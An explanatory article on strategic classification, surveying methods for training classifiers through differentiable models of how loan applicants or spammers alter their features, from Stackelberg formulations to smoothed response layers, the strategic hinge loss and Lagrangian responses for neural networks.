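# Training classifiers through a differentiable model of how people respond to them

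## The problem: people adapt to a published classifier

In machine learning, strategic classification deals with people who know how a classifier will judge them and can change their data beforehand. Banks, universities and employers use trained classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, a place or an interview. Applicants who know the rule have a reason to tailor their applications to it, and once enough of them do, the data the classifier receives no longer resemble the data it was trained on. One family of training methods tries to account for this by putting a model of the applicants' reaction inside the training objective and differentiating through it. This fits the classifier to the data that the model predicts applicants will submit after reacting.

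*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning: Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) mentions some familiar examples of this adaptation, such as people who open extra credit accounts before applying for a loan and students who switch schools to raise their class rank. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a more stylised case. An admissions office might want to use the number of books in a household, because it correlates strongly with a child's success at school. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number counts can buy more of them. Hardt and colleagues think keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, because rules leak, outsiders can often infer them from past decisions, and regulation sometimes requires disclosure.

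The learner is the party that trains and publishes the classifier, and the users are the people it classifies. A user's features, x, are the numbers the classifier uses to describe that user, such as income or the count of open credit lines. The label, y, is the fact the learner wants to predict, such as whether the user will repay. A score function uses adjustable parameters, θ, to turn the features into a single number. The decision h(x) is yes if the score is at or above a threshold and no if it is below. Training by gradient descent means repeatedly measuring the errors on past cases with a loss function, computing how the loss changes with each parameter, and moving the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

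### The game

The idea of treating this as a game in which the learner moves first came from spam filtering. Earlier work had mostly assumed either that the spammer's only aim was to hurt the filter or that both sides chose at the same time. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, objected that a fraudster's profit is not simply the email provider's loss, and that a spammer who can probe the filter can learn about it before acting. They used a Stackelberg competition, the economists' term for a game in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it and reacts. In their model, the learner commits to a filter, and then a "data generator", a single player representing all senders of email, alters the messages at a cost that grows with the squared distance between old and new.

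Hardt and colleagues gave the problem the form that most later work uses. The learner, who has labelled examples and knows what changes cost, publishes h. Each user, who knows h and the costs, then picks new features x' to present. The learner's payoff is the share of users for whom h(x') agrees with the true label of the *original* x. The user's choice is the best response:

Δ(x) = argmax over x' of [ h(x') − c(x, x') ]

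The "argmax" is the x' at which the bracket is largest. The function c(x, x') is the manipulation cost, the user's cost of moving from x to x', whether or not the change is honest. Under this formula, a user whom the classifier already accepts stays put. A rejected user finds the accepted point with the lowest manipulation cost and moves there if that cost is less than the value of acceptance. Otherwise, the user stays put.

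Only the cost function limits how far anyone moves. Common choices are a multiple of the distance between x and x', or of the squared distance, which gives small changes a low cost and large ones a prohibitive cost. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that changing features such as date of birth is given an infinite cost. Hardt and colleagues concentrate on costs they call separable, where each position has its own value and the cost of moving is the difference between the two values. For example, the cost of going from 50 books to 100 is 50 books, whoever the buyer is.

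This set-up makes two simplifications that matter later. First, it assumes users know h exactly. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) drops this assumption and models users who are unsure which classifier they will face. Second, it assumes the label never changes, so a student who studies harder is treated the same as one who buys books. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) argues that this assumption is often too restrictive, since the same action can change both a feature and the outcome it helps predict.

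Papers code the classifier's decision differently, which affects comparisons between them. Some use 0 and 1, so going from no to yes is worth 1 to the user. Others, including Hardt and colleagues, use −1 and +1, so the same change is worth 2. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) uses the second coding, so a rational user in its model never accepts a cost above 2. With the same cost formula, users go twice as far under the second coding when cost is proportional to distance, and about 1.4 times as far when it is proportional to squared distance. Behaviour depends only on the ratio of gain to cost, so a cost function copied into a paper that uses the other coding describes a different population.

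### Risk on the data that a classifier brings about

In ordinary learning the yardstick is risk, the expected loss over the population that the data came from. Here the useful yardstick is the expected loss after users have reacted. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, call it the strategic risk. With ℓ for the loss, and with the best response written as Δ(x; θ) because it depends on the classifier's parameters, it is

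SR(θ) = E[ ℓ(θ; Δ(x; θ), y) ]

where E is the average over users' original features and labels. The parameters appear twice. They decide how the classifier judges a given set of features, and they also decide which features users present. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, propose to minimise the average of this quantity over a training sample, which they call strategic empirical risk minimisation. The sample holds features from before anyone reacted, so the learner has to supply Δ itself, as an assumption. That assumed map from original features and classifier to presented features is the response model.

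A more general description leaves out users and their motives altogether. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, define a distribution map D, which assigns to every choice of parameters θ the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on its own distribution:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(θ; z) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

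Strategic classification gives one specific form of the map D. A case drawn from D(θ) is a user from the original population, with the features replaced by the best response to θ and the label unchanged. With this D, the performative risk equals the strategic risk, and the learner's best move in the Stackelberg game is the performative optimum, the model with the lowest performative risk.

The general version also covers cases in which nobody is trying to get a favorable decision. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The drawback of this generality is that D doesn't specify a mechanism. It also doesn't specify how long the population takes to settle, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that loan applicants might need a good while to learn what works. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) stress in *Performative Prediction: Past and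 Future* that data gathered under one model generally provide no information about how another would perform once deployed. Retraining on fresh data can therefore settle on a stable point, a model that performs best on the data produced by its own deployment, without finding the optimum. A learner with a response model can at least compute what would happen under a classifier it has never tried.

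### A loan example

Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants who start above 0.5 will repay and the others will not, even if their scores change. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising the score costs five times the size of the increase, so it is worth raising the score by up to 0.2 to get a loan, but no more.

If nobody reacted, a threshold of 0.5 would make no errors. Once the bank publishes it, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 moves up to 0.5 and gets a loan, but none of them will repay. They are a fifth of all applicants, so the error rate is 20%.

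Now suppose the bank sets the threshold at 0.7. Applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 move up to it, while those below 0.5 stay where they are because the move isn't worthwhile for them. Everyone who will repay gets a loan and nobody else does, so the error is zero. More generally, a threshold t admits everyone who starts above t − 0.2, so the strategic risk in this example is the distance between t and 0.7.

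The error rate does not include what applicants who will repay must spend to meet the new threshold. Two in five of them must now spend something to prove they will repay, on average half of what the loan is worth to them, and 95% for someone who starts at 0.51. Applicants spend the same total under both thresholds, with a fifth of them moving by 0.1 on average, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 shifts the spending from people who should not get a loan to people who should. The literature calls what qualified users must spend the social burden. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove a version of this trade-off for any cost that depends suitably on the likelihood of a good outcome. They show that the learner's best threshold is never lower than it would be if nobody reacted, and that the burden never falls as the threshold rises.

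In this example, the way decisions are coded also has practical consequences. Suppose the bank's analyst keeps the cost formula but codes decisions as −1 and +1. The model now predicts that applicants will move by up to 0.4, so the analyst sets the threshold at 0.9. Real applicants still move by at most 0.2, so the bank rejects everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. The error is 20% again, but this time the bank is rejecting people who would have repaid.

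Gradient descent has not been needed so far, because the bank only has to raise its threshold by the distance applicants can move. The same method works for a classifier that weighs several features linearly, when all users face the same known cost. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, note that moving the boundary back by the distance users can move gives every user, after reacting, the label they had before. For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues likewise reduce the learner's problem to a search for one number. But the squared distance between two sets of features is not a separable cost. Hardt and colleagues also prove that for general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Learners who want realistic costs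 or flexible score functions therefore have to approximate, and the standard tool for fitting a model approximately is gradient descent.

### Where the gradient fails

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes gradually with the parameters. A classifier's decision flips abruptly from no to yes, so the standard approach in ordinary classification is to train on a smooth loss that depends on how far the score lies from the threshold. This is enough as long as the features stay fixed. In strategic classification, people change their features in response to the classifier, and the features that determine the score can also jump as the parameters change.

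An applicant with an original score of 0.45 does nothing as the bank raises its threshold from zero to 0.45. Between 0.45 and 0.65, the applicant presents a score exactly equal to the threshold. At 0.65, changing the score costs as much as the loan is worth, so the applicant gives up and the presented score drops back to 0.45. For this applicant, the bank benefits from a stricter rule only at that point. The derivative of the presented score exists on either side of it but carries no information about the drop.

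Ignoring the jump can move the threshold in the wrong direction as well as slow training. Suppose the bank starts at 0.5, applies the usual logistic loss to the gap between presented score and threshold, and averages the derivative over its applicants. Applicants who started between 0.3 and 0.5 all present a score exactly at the threshold and would follow it in either direction, so their loss does not change and they contribute nothing to the derivative. Raising the threshold would reduce the loss for applicants below 0.3, by putting them more clearly on the rejected side, while lowering it would reduce the loss for those above 0.5, who would be more clearly accepted. The second group is larger and, on average, closer to the threshold, where the loss changes faster, so the gradient step lowers the threshold even though the best one is at 0.7.

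Brückner and Scheffer noted in 2011 that the solution of the follower's problem is generally not differentiable in the learner's parameters, even when the follower's costs are smooth. They avoided this by restricting the game to followers whose loss is smooth and convex and who can move in any direction. This excludes users who get the full benefit at the threshold and nothing below it. Levanon and Rosenfeld identify the argmax as the main obstacle to training on the strategic risk, and five years later Geary and colleagues still describe the best response as "typically discontinuous and non-differentiable". To use gradients, the learner has to replace these all-or-nothing users with ones who respond gradually, which means training against behaviour that differs somewhat from what the original model predicts.

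## Making the response differentiable for linear classifiers

In 2021 Levanon and Rosenfeld complained that work on strategic classification was almost all theory and that its algorithms were not widely used. They proposed computing each user's response during training, as an extra, differentiable step between the data and the loss. They call this step a strategic response layer. In a neural network, a layer turns inputs into outputs and can pass derivatives back through itself. This one takes a user's original features and the classifier's parameters, and outputs the features the user will present.

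The basic version is for linear classifiers, which give a user with features x the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. Decisions are coded as +1 and −1, so being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 to a user. The decision boundary is always at a score of 0, so raising b makes the classifier more lenient.

### Turning the step into a slope

A user's best response jumps because the benefit jumps, from −1 just below the boundary to +1 on it. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace that step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

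σ_τ(z) = ½ √((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½ √((z/τ − 1)² + 1)

Here z is the score. The curve starts near −1 for very low scores, passes through 0 at the boundary and levels off near +1. The temperature τ sets how gradual the rise is, and as τ falls towards zero, the curve approaches the original step. The smoothed response is the x' that maximises σ_τ(w·x' + b) − c(x, x').

In an example with a single feature, w = 1 and b = 0, the feature equals the score, and the manipulation cost is the squared distance moved. In the original model, a user who starts at −0.5 moves to exactly 0, because the move has a manipulation cost of 0.25 and a gain of 2. Any user who starts less than √2 (about 1.41) below the boundary also moves to exactly 0.

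With τ = 1, the same user stops at about −0.15, because moving the rest of the way to the boundary would raise the curve's value by only 0.105 and add 0.127 to the cost. This simulated user has incurred a cost of 0.12 and is still rejected, which never happens in the original model. With τ = 0.2, the user instead moves past the boundary to about 0.26. The curve is only halfway up at a score of 0, so the gain from moving further still exceeds the cost, whereas in the original model any movement past the boundary is wasted.

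Smoothing also makes accepted users move. A user who starts at 0.5 has nothing to gain by moving in the original model, but at τ = 1 the user moves up to about 0.77.

### The convex-concave procedure

The sigmoid looks odd because Levanon and Rosenfeld built it from a convex part and a concave part. The first square root is a convex function of the score (it curves upwards), and the second, with its minus sign, is concave (it curves downwards). They allow only convex manipulation costs, so subtracting the cost adds another concave term. Standard solvers can reliably maximise a concave function because it has no lesser peak where they could get stuck, but here the first square root is not concave.

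The convex-concave procedure, an existing method from the optimisation literature, deals with this term by repeated approximation:

1. Start at the user's original features.
2. Replace the convex term with its tangent at the current point, which leaves a concave problem.
3. Solve that problem and move to the solution.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the point stops moving.

A tangent to a convex curve touches it at one point and lies below it elsewhere. The approximate objective therefore never exceeds the smoothed one and equals it at the current point, so a step that improves the approximation can't make the user worse off on the smoothed objective. For the user at −0.5 with τ = 1, the successive points are −0.196, −0.154 and −0.150, converging to −0.149. Levanon and Rosenfeld report that most of their runs stopped within five rounds. They ran everything on a laptop and reduced overhead by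 solving for a whole batch of users in one solver call.

The procedure guarantees only a local maximum, a point that beats its neighbours. This turns out to matter at low temperatures.

### Differentiating the solution

In the forward pass, which computes the learner's loss, the procedure runs to the end and its last point serves as the user's presented features. The backward pass, which computes the derivatives, uses only the concave problem from the last round, whose exact solution is the presented features. Levanon and Rosenfeld pass this problem to a convex optimisation layer, a solver that returns a problem's solution together with the derivatives of that solution with respect to the problem's parameters.

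Such derivatives exist because of what it means to be at a peak. The slope of the user's objective is zero there. If b changes a little, the presented feature x' has to change by just enough to keep the slope at zero, and that condition determines the size of the change. For the one-feature example it gives

dx'/db = σ″ / (2 − σ″)

where σ″ is the second derivative of the sigmoid at the presented score, and the 2 is the second derivative of the squared cost. With several features the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. The layer works on the last approximation, with the point of tangency held fixed, so its answer can differ slightly from this formula.

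The rest of training proceeds as usual, with a standard loss evaluated on the presented features and the original label. The gradient reaches w and b through both the score and the features that users choose. Levanon and Rosenfeld needed no more than about seven passes over the data in most runs.

### Why train at one temperature and test at another

Levanon and Rosenfeld train at τ = 1 and simulate their test users at τ = 0.2. They do not explain the difference, saying only that the results are robust to other values, but the worked example suggests a possible reason. The table follows the user who starts at −0.5. Its last column shows how far below the boundary a user can start and still cross it when the convex-concave procedure computes the smoothed responses.

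| Response | Presented score | Change in presented score per unit of b | Greatest distance crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Smoothed, τ = 1 | −0.15 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| Smoothed, τ = 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

In the original model, this user follows the boundary, like the bank's applicants between 0.3 and 0.5, and so gives the learner no signal. At τ = 0.2, the user cancels five sixths of any small change in b. At τ = 1, the user hardly reacts to b, and the full change shows up in the score. The higher temperature describes this user less accurately but gives the learner a usable gradient.

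Low temperatures also bring back the jump that smoothing was supposed to remove. At τ = 0.2, the objective of a user well below the boundary has two peaks, one near the starting point and one on the far side of the boundary. The procedure climbs from the starting point and stops at the first peak it reaches. A user who starts at −0.66 ends up at 0.24, while a user who starts at −0.67 gets no further than −0.54. Users starting as low as about −1.07 would do better on the smoothed objective by crossing, but the procedure can stop before reaching the second peak. With this cost function and w = 1, the second peak can appear only when τ is below about 0.48, so at τ = 1 every user's response changes gradually.

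The derivative above grows without limit as σ″ approaches 2 near the point where the jump returns. *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (2023) describes the same trade-off for auctions. A low temperature distorts the game less, but it makes gradients near the old discontinuity so large that finite-sample estimates are very noisy. The paper's rule of thumb is to lower the temperature only until the distortion is as small as the sampling error, since lowering it further makes no measurable difference.

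At a high temperature, the learner trains against simulated users who move too little. At τ = 1, these users cross from at most 0.35 below the boundary, while people who followed the original model would cross from up to four times as far. A boundary fitted to the simulated users would therefore be too lenient for real ones. The learner can partly correct for this because the sigmoid depends on the score divided by τ. Doubling w and b leaves every decision unchanged but affects simulated users in the same way as halving the temperature, raising the greatest distance they cross from 0.35 to 0.71. The learner can therefore change how strongly simulated users react by rescaling its parameters, even with τ fixed, though this would not affect users who respond to the actual decisions.

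### The spam experiment

The main test of the method repeats an experiment by Hardt and colleagues on data from a large social network. The dataset has 7,076 examples, half genuine and half spam, with 15 features such as the number of words in a post, how many phone numbers it contains and how many followers its author has. The classifier should accept genuine users, and spammers want to pass for them.

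The manipulation cost combines a linear part with squared distance. The linear part applies only to movement in one hand-picked direction, so movement at right angles to it has zero cost. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues needs a separable cost of this kind. Used alone, it would make for a strange test, because users could reach the accepted region at zero cost if the classifier's weights pointed even slightly away from the chosen direction. Both papers therefore include some squared distance in their tests. Levanon and Rosenfeld vary its share, γ, and their method trains on the full mixture.

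When nobody games the classifier, its accuracy is 81%. When users game it and the learner has ignored this, accuracy drops to about 54%. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reaches at most about 69%, when γ is close to zero, and falls quickly to 50% as γ grows. Levanon and Rosenfeld's method reaches about 80% once γ is at least 0.2, recovering nearly all the accuracy lost to gaming.

The experiment used real posts and accounts but simulated the users' reactions. The test users follow the same smoothed formula as the training users, at a lower temperature and with the cost function that the learner was given. The experiment therefore shows that gradient training finds a classifier that performs well if people respond as the model assumes, but it doesn't test whether they do. The comparison with Hardt and colleagues also reflects the benefit of knowing the right cost more than the benefit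 of differentiating through responses, since their algorithm had to assume a cost that the test users did not have.

Results are similar on three other datasets, which cover credit default, card fraud and firms in financial distress. The method's accuracy stays close to the accuracy achieved without gaming when squared-distance costs are at half, normal and double scale. Levanon and Rosenfeld also use the layer when the learner knows the costs only roughly, when users' features can change only in certain combinations, and when the learner adds penalties to protect users' welfare.

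### A shortcut for linear rules

For a linear classifier and a cost based on distance, the original best response has a formula, so the learner doesn't need to smooth anything or run a solver. Suppose a user has a negative score, w·x + b < 0, and moving by a vector d costs its length ‖d‖. The move changes the score by w·d, which can't exceed ‖w‖ ‖d‖ and reaches that value only when d points in the same direction as w. The cheapest way to the boundary is therefore straight along w. The move must raise the score by −(w·x + b), so the user arrives at

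x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

This is the projection of x onto the boundary, at distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ from x. (*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* prints the formula with ‖w‖ in place of ‖w‖², which is correct only when w has length 1.) Acceptance is worth 2, so the user moves to x* if the distance is at most 2 and otherwise stays at x.

It follows that the classifier ends up accepting everyone whose original features satisfy

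w·x + b + 2‖w‖ ≥ 0

Gaming has the same effect on decisions as adding 2‖w‖ to every score, so the decisions can be computed without the response or its argmax. If the cost is the squared distance, users move by up to √2 instead of 2, and the added term is √2 ‖w‖.

The added term also corrects the direction of the gradient step in the bank example, where an ordinary step lowered the threshold from 0.5 although the best threshold was 0.7. Applicants there could raise their scores by up to 0.2. If the bank adds 0.2 to each original score and then applies the same logistic loss, a gradient step from 0.5 raises the threshold, and the loss is lowest at exactly 0.7.

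Other distance-like costs change only the size of the shift. When the cost is the sum of the absolute changes in all features, the best plan is to change only the feature with the largest weight, and that weight replaces ‖w‖. In general, ‖w‖ is replaced by the dual norm of w, which is the largest increase in score that one unit of cost can produce. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* derives a version in which each feature has its own cost per unit and only increases are costly. If feature j has weight w_j and unit cost α_j, and acceptance has value β, users can profitably raise their score by up to β times the largest ratio w_j/α_j, and they do so by changing only the feature with that ratio.

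Any cost that depends only on the change x' − x, such as the mixed cost in the spam experiment, gives all users the same maximum gain in score. Under the original all-or-nothing model, the learner could therefore have solved one small convex problem for each new w, instead of several for every user, and shifted all the scores by the result.

### The strategic hinge loss

A learner still needs a smooth loss to train on. A common choice is the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y·score}, which is zero when the score is on the correct side of the boundary by at least 1 and grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, show why the hinge loss works badly when applied to the score a user presents after moving. Users whose scores start between −2‖w‖ and 0 all present a score of 0, so each has a loss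 of exactly 1, whether or not they are qualified, and small changes in the weights do not change that loss.

The adaptation also removes the reason for using a hinge loss. When several linear rules separate the training examples perfectly, the hinge loss with a penalty on large weights favours the rule with the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Rules with wide margins tend to work well on new data. But the margin is zero once any user has moved onto the boundary, so it is zero for every rule that lets anyone move, and the learner cannot use it to choose among them.

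Levanon and Rosenfeld's solution is to measure distance on the original features. They ask how far a user's starting point would have to shift before the final decision, after the response, came out differently. For a linear rule with the distance cost above, this gives the strategic hinge loss:

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b + 2‖w‖)}

This loss is the ordinary hinge loss with the shift added to the score. Its derivative with respect to w includes the effect of w on how far users can raise their scores, so standard gradient methods work without an inner optimisation. Levanon and Rosenfeld also prove a guarantee for new data that closely matches the usual one. The main difference is that r, the length of the longest feature vector, becomes r + 2 in one term, because users can move their features by a distance of up to 2.

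They compared the strategic hinge with the naive hinge on small synthetic datasets, with 50 training examples and 2,500 simulated test users. On easy problems, both losses came close to the best possible accuracy when given all the training data, but the strategic hinge needed fewer examples to get there. On a harder problem, the naive hinge never reached the best accuracy. It also did poorly on the training data, so the cause was failed optimisation, not overfitting.

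Part of that failure may come from how they made the naive version differentiable. They multiplied the projection step by a gate, a logistic function of (−s)(s + 2), where s is the user's signed distance from the boundary. The product is positive for users between −2 and 0, who ought to move, and negative for the rest. But the product never exceeds 1, so the gate never exceeds 0.73. A user at −1, for example, stops at −0.27. No simulated user who starts below the boundary reaches it, so the naive learner trained on a population in which gaming always fails.

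For unqualified users, the extra term in the strategic hinge makes the loss rise with ‖w‖, and the loss stays convex. For qualified users, the term enters with a minus sign, which makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may settle in a local minimum that isn't the global one. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* finds that the right remedy is to penalise the dual norm of w. With the ordinary distance cost, adding 2‖w‖ to a qualified user's loss turns it into max{2‖w‖, 1 − w·x − b}, which is convex. A large enough penalty therefore removes the non-convexity, though it may also shrink the weights more than the data would justify.

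### What the shortcut gives up

For linear rules and simple costs, the strategic hinge is the better starting point. It represents the original users exactly, whereas the smoothed layer moves them to −0.15 or 0.26, and it has no temperature to choose. Geary and colleagues say the closed form lets learners train robust linear classifiers without solving the two-level problem.

The shifted loss contains the outcome of a response but not the presented features x'. A learner who cares about what users did to get accepted also needs x', for example because the action changes the label or some actions are more wasteful than others. When total effort is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, x' can also change abruptly. Suppose two features take equal effort to change and have weights 1.00 and 1.01. Users put all their effort into the second, but a tiny adjustment to the weights moves all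 of it to the first. The shift in the score changes continuously during this switch, so the strategic hinge only has a kink, but a loss that depends on which feature users improved would jump.

The shift must also be the same for everyone, or at least easy to calculate for each user. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* deals with a case where it isn't. The learner announces several possible linear rules and privately picks one, and cautious users move only if they can satisfy all of them. How much a user can gain then depends on where that user starts. The paper keeps the form of the strategic hinge but calculates a separate bonus for each user from an approximate boundary. Where this calculation would pick the largest or smallest of several values, the paper uses a softmax, an average weighted towards the extreme value, so that every announced rule receives some gradient. On synthetic data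 with simulated users, a learner that ignored gaming scored 62.9%, the ordinary strategic hinge 88.4%, and the new loss with three announced rules 99.2%. Much of that last gain comes from being able to leave users uncertain about the rule, since with a single rule the method is equivalent to the ordinary strategic hinge.

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) presents a differentiable training method for users who can't change their features and choose only whether to apply.

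*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) instead leaves the jumps in place, for a broader class of games in which a leader trains a predictor to choose a strategy and a follower then picks an action. Where small changes leave the follower's action the same, the ordinary gradient is valid and the method uses it. Separate updates move the leader's strategy across the borders where the action switches, and a filter selects among the candidates from both kinds of update. This avoids distorting the follower's behaviour, but the search across borders is a heuristic and, according to the paper, the gradient becomes unreliable near the borders.

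The smoothed layer can handle models that aren't fully linear, as long as the score is linear in the features that users can change. Levanon and Rosenfeld use the layer to train a recurrent neural network, a model that reads a sequence one step at a time, on the financial histories of 422 firms. A firm can't alter its past, so it can change only the figures for the last period in response to the classifier, and these enter the score linearly. The network beats one trained without accounting for gaming by roughly 15 percentage points.

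They also suggest letting users move directly in the space of a network's last hidden layer, where the score is again linear. This assumes that people can adjust the network's internal quantities and that the learner knows the cost function for those adjustments, which makes sense only if the quantities correspond to something a person can change. Geary and colleagues object that the method still relies on convexity in the inputs, which non-linear classifiers generally lack. If a network mixes the changeable features with everything else from its first layer onwards, there is no projection formula, and the problem that the convex-concave procedure has to solve is no longer concave.

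## Computing responses to neural networks

Under a linear rule, every user who moves goes in the same direction. A neural network's boundary can bend, so the easiest way across it depends on where a user starts. Searching for that route in small steps is unreliable, because the score can have several peaks and the boundary can have several crossing points that are each easier to reach than the points around them. The smoothed layer of Levanon and Rosenfeld doesn't cover this case, so using an ordinary network on features that users can change requires another way to simulate their responses.

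The network computes a score f(x; θ) and accepts a user whose score is at least 0. Decisions are again +1 and −1. The manipulation cost is the squared distance moved divided by 2ε, so a larger ε lowers this cost. Since acceptance is worth 2, no rational user moves farther than 2√ε.

### Climbing the score

A common shortcut replaces the yes-or-no decision in the user's objective with the score itself. The simulated user then picks the x' that maximises

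f(x'; θ) − ‖x' − x‖² / (2ε)

This objective has a slope everywhere the score does, so the learner can find x' by gradient ascent. Geary and colleagues call the result the gradient response. For a linear score w·x + b, the slope of the score is w at every point and the slope of the cost is (x' − x)/ε. The two balance at

x' = x + εw

Every user makes this same move, whether they start just below the boundary, far below it or well above it.

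The formula comes from a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, where it is exact. Users in the simulation benefit from every reduction in their predicted risk of default. That could describe borrowers whose interest rate depends on the score, but not applicants who only need to pass a threshold.

With a single feature and w = 1, b = 0 and ε = 1, users who care only about acceptance will move up by as much as 2 to reach the boundary, and stop there. Under the gradient response, every user moves up by 1, at a cost of 0.5. A user at −0.5 ends at 0.5, at four times the cost of reaching the boundary. A user at −1.5 stops at −0.5 and is still rejected, although crossing would have cost 1.125, less than acceptance is worth to the user. A user at 3 moves to 4 and gains nothing.

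As with the smoothed layer, rescaling the weights changes how simulated users behave but not whom the classifier accepts. If the learner multiplies w by 3, the simulated users move by 3 and give up 4.5 in utility, more than twice what acceptance is worth. If the learner divides w by 10, they move by 0.1 and hardly anyone crosses the decision boundary. With a network, x' − x equals ε times the slope of the score at x', so users move farther where the score is steeper. That slope changes throughout training, so the simulated population does too.

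### The cheapest crossing

Geary and colleagues take the gain out of the user's objective and make acceptance a condition. A rejected user looks for the x' that

minimises c(x, x') subject to f(x'; θ) ≥ γ and c(x, x') < 2

where γ is a small positive margin that puts the user just inside the accepted region. If no x' meets both conditions, the user stays at x. Apart from the margin, this is the original best response written in a different way.

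To solve it with gradient steps, they combine the cost and the two conditions in one function, called a Lagrangian:

L(x', μ₁, μ₂) = c(x, x') − μ₁ (f(x'; θ) − γ) + μ₂ (c(x, x') − 2)

The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ are non-negative numbers that set how heavily L penalizes violations of the conditions. The algorithm moves x' in the direction that lowers L and the multipliers in the direction that raises L, and resets any multiplier that drops below zero.

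In the one-feature example, a user who starts at −1 has no reason to move at first, because μ₁ is zero. Because the score is too low, each step raises μ₁, which makes a higher score worth more to the user. If the user overshoots, μ₁ falls again. The search settles with the user at the margin and μ₁ close to 1. For a user at −2.5, crossing has a cost of more than 3, so no point satisfies both conditions and both multipliers keep growing until the search stops.

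The minus sign in front of μ₁ is essential. The 2026 paper prints a plus, which would reverse the first condition. For a user below the boundary, μ₁ would then shrink to zero and the user would not move. The earlier workshop version, *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025), has the minus sign. The plus is almost certainly a misprint, since the simulated users in the 2026 experiments do cross the boundary.

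The gradient response sets μ₁ to 1 and μ₂ to 0 in the Lagrangian for every user. Under a linear rule, however, a user at distance d from the boundary needs μ₁ = d / (ε‖w‖) to land exactly on it. A fixed μ₁ can therefore be right only for users at one distance, whereas the Lagrangian method finds a separate value for each user.

Geary and colleagues run the search for 1,000 iterations on each batch of users. They then check that each user is accepted and that the cost of the move is less than 2. If either check fails, they return the user to x. They apply the same checks to the gradient response. On a two-dimensional example with a linear classifier, the Lagrangian response reproduced the closed-form best response. The gradient response moved some users too far and failed to move others who could have been accepted.

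With a curved boundary, the search may still end at the wrong crossing. Both papers say that the method is guaranteed to find the best response if the score and the cost are convex in the user's features. But with the minus sign in place, the guarantee holds when the score is concave, because the accepted region is then convex and only one point in it is nearest to the user. With a convex score, the search can go in the wrong direction. Suppose the classifier rejects everyone between −1 and 3, and the score is lowest at 0. With ε = 1, a user at 0.5 could get accepted by moving to −1, at a cost of 1.125. But the score rises to the right of 0, so gradient steps move the user towards 3, which would cost 3.125. The check then returns the user to 0.5, and the learner wrongly treats this user as unable to game the classifier.

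### Counting who gets across

Nobody can observe the true best response to a network, so Geary and colleagues compare methods for approximating it by measuring their agreement with each other. In their terms, a method games a user if it changes that user's decision. The agreement between two methods is the number of users that both game, divided by the number that at least one games. It is 1 if they game the same users and 0 if they have none in common.

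They call a method reputable if every user it games would also be accepted under the best response. The checks ensure this, because a user who passes them has found a feasible change that gets them accepted, so the best response would get them accepted too. A reputable method's agreement with the best response is then the share of truly gameable users that it games. The total number of gameable users is unknown but the same for every method, so the reputable method that games more users has the higher agreement.

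The table gives the percentage of points that each method games on nine datasets, for classifiers trained without regard to gaming. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units.

| Dataset | Linear, gradient | Linear, Lagrangian | Network, gradient | Network, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 3.05 | 24.45 | 0.40 | 12.80 |
| Credit card default | 1.27 | 6.02 | 1.67 | 4.70 |
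| Employee | 0.00 | 0.32 | 17.29 | 15.57 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 3.83 | 24.92 | 4.97 | 20.85 |
| Houses | 1.45 | 10.76 | 1.31 | 9.54 |
| HR analytics | 3.76 | 8.77 | 4.38 | 13.26 |
| Mobile c36 | 34.98 | 37.64 | 0.00 | 28.75 |
| Statlog | 1.50 | 32.00 | 1.50 | 25.50 |
| Water quality | 0.00 | 16.76 | 0.73 | 12.75 |

In 17 of the 18 comparisons, more users game the classifier under the Lagrangian response than under the gradient response, often several times as many. The zeros for the gradient response can be explained by how far it moves users. Under a linear rule, it moves everyone by ε‖w‖, so small weights leave nearly everyone short of the boundary. Once ε‖w‖ reaches 2√ε, every move costs at least 2 and the check cancels all of them. If ε‖w‖ were just below 2√ε, the method would find almost everyone who can cross.

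The exception is the network on the Employee data, where the gradient response finds a way past the network for 17.29% of users and the Lagrangian response for 15.57%. The 95% intervals overlap, but every user counted by either method really can get through, so the Lagrangian search must have missed at least 1.7% of the users in that test.

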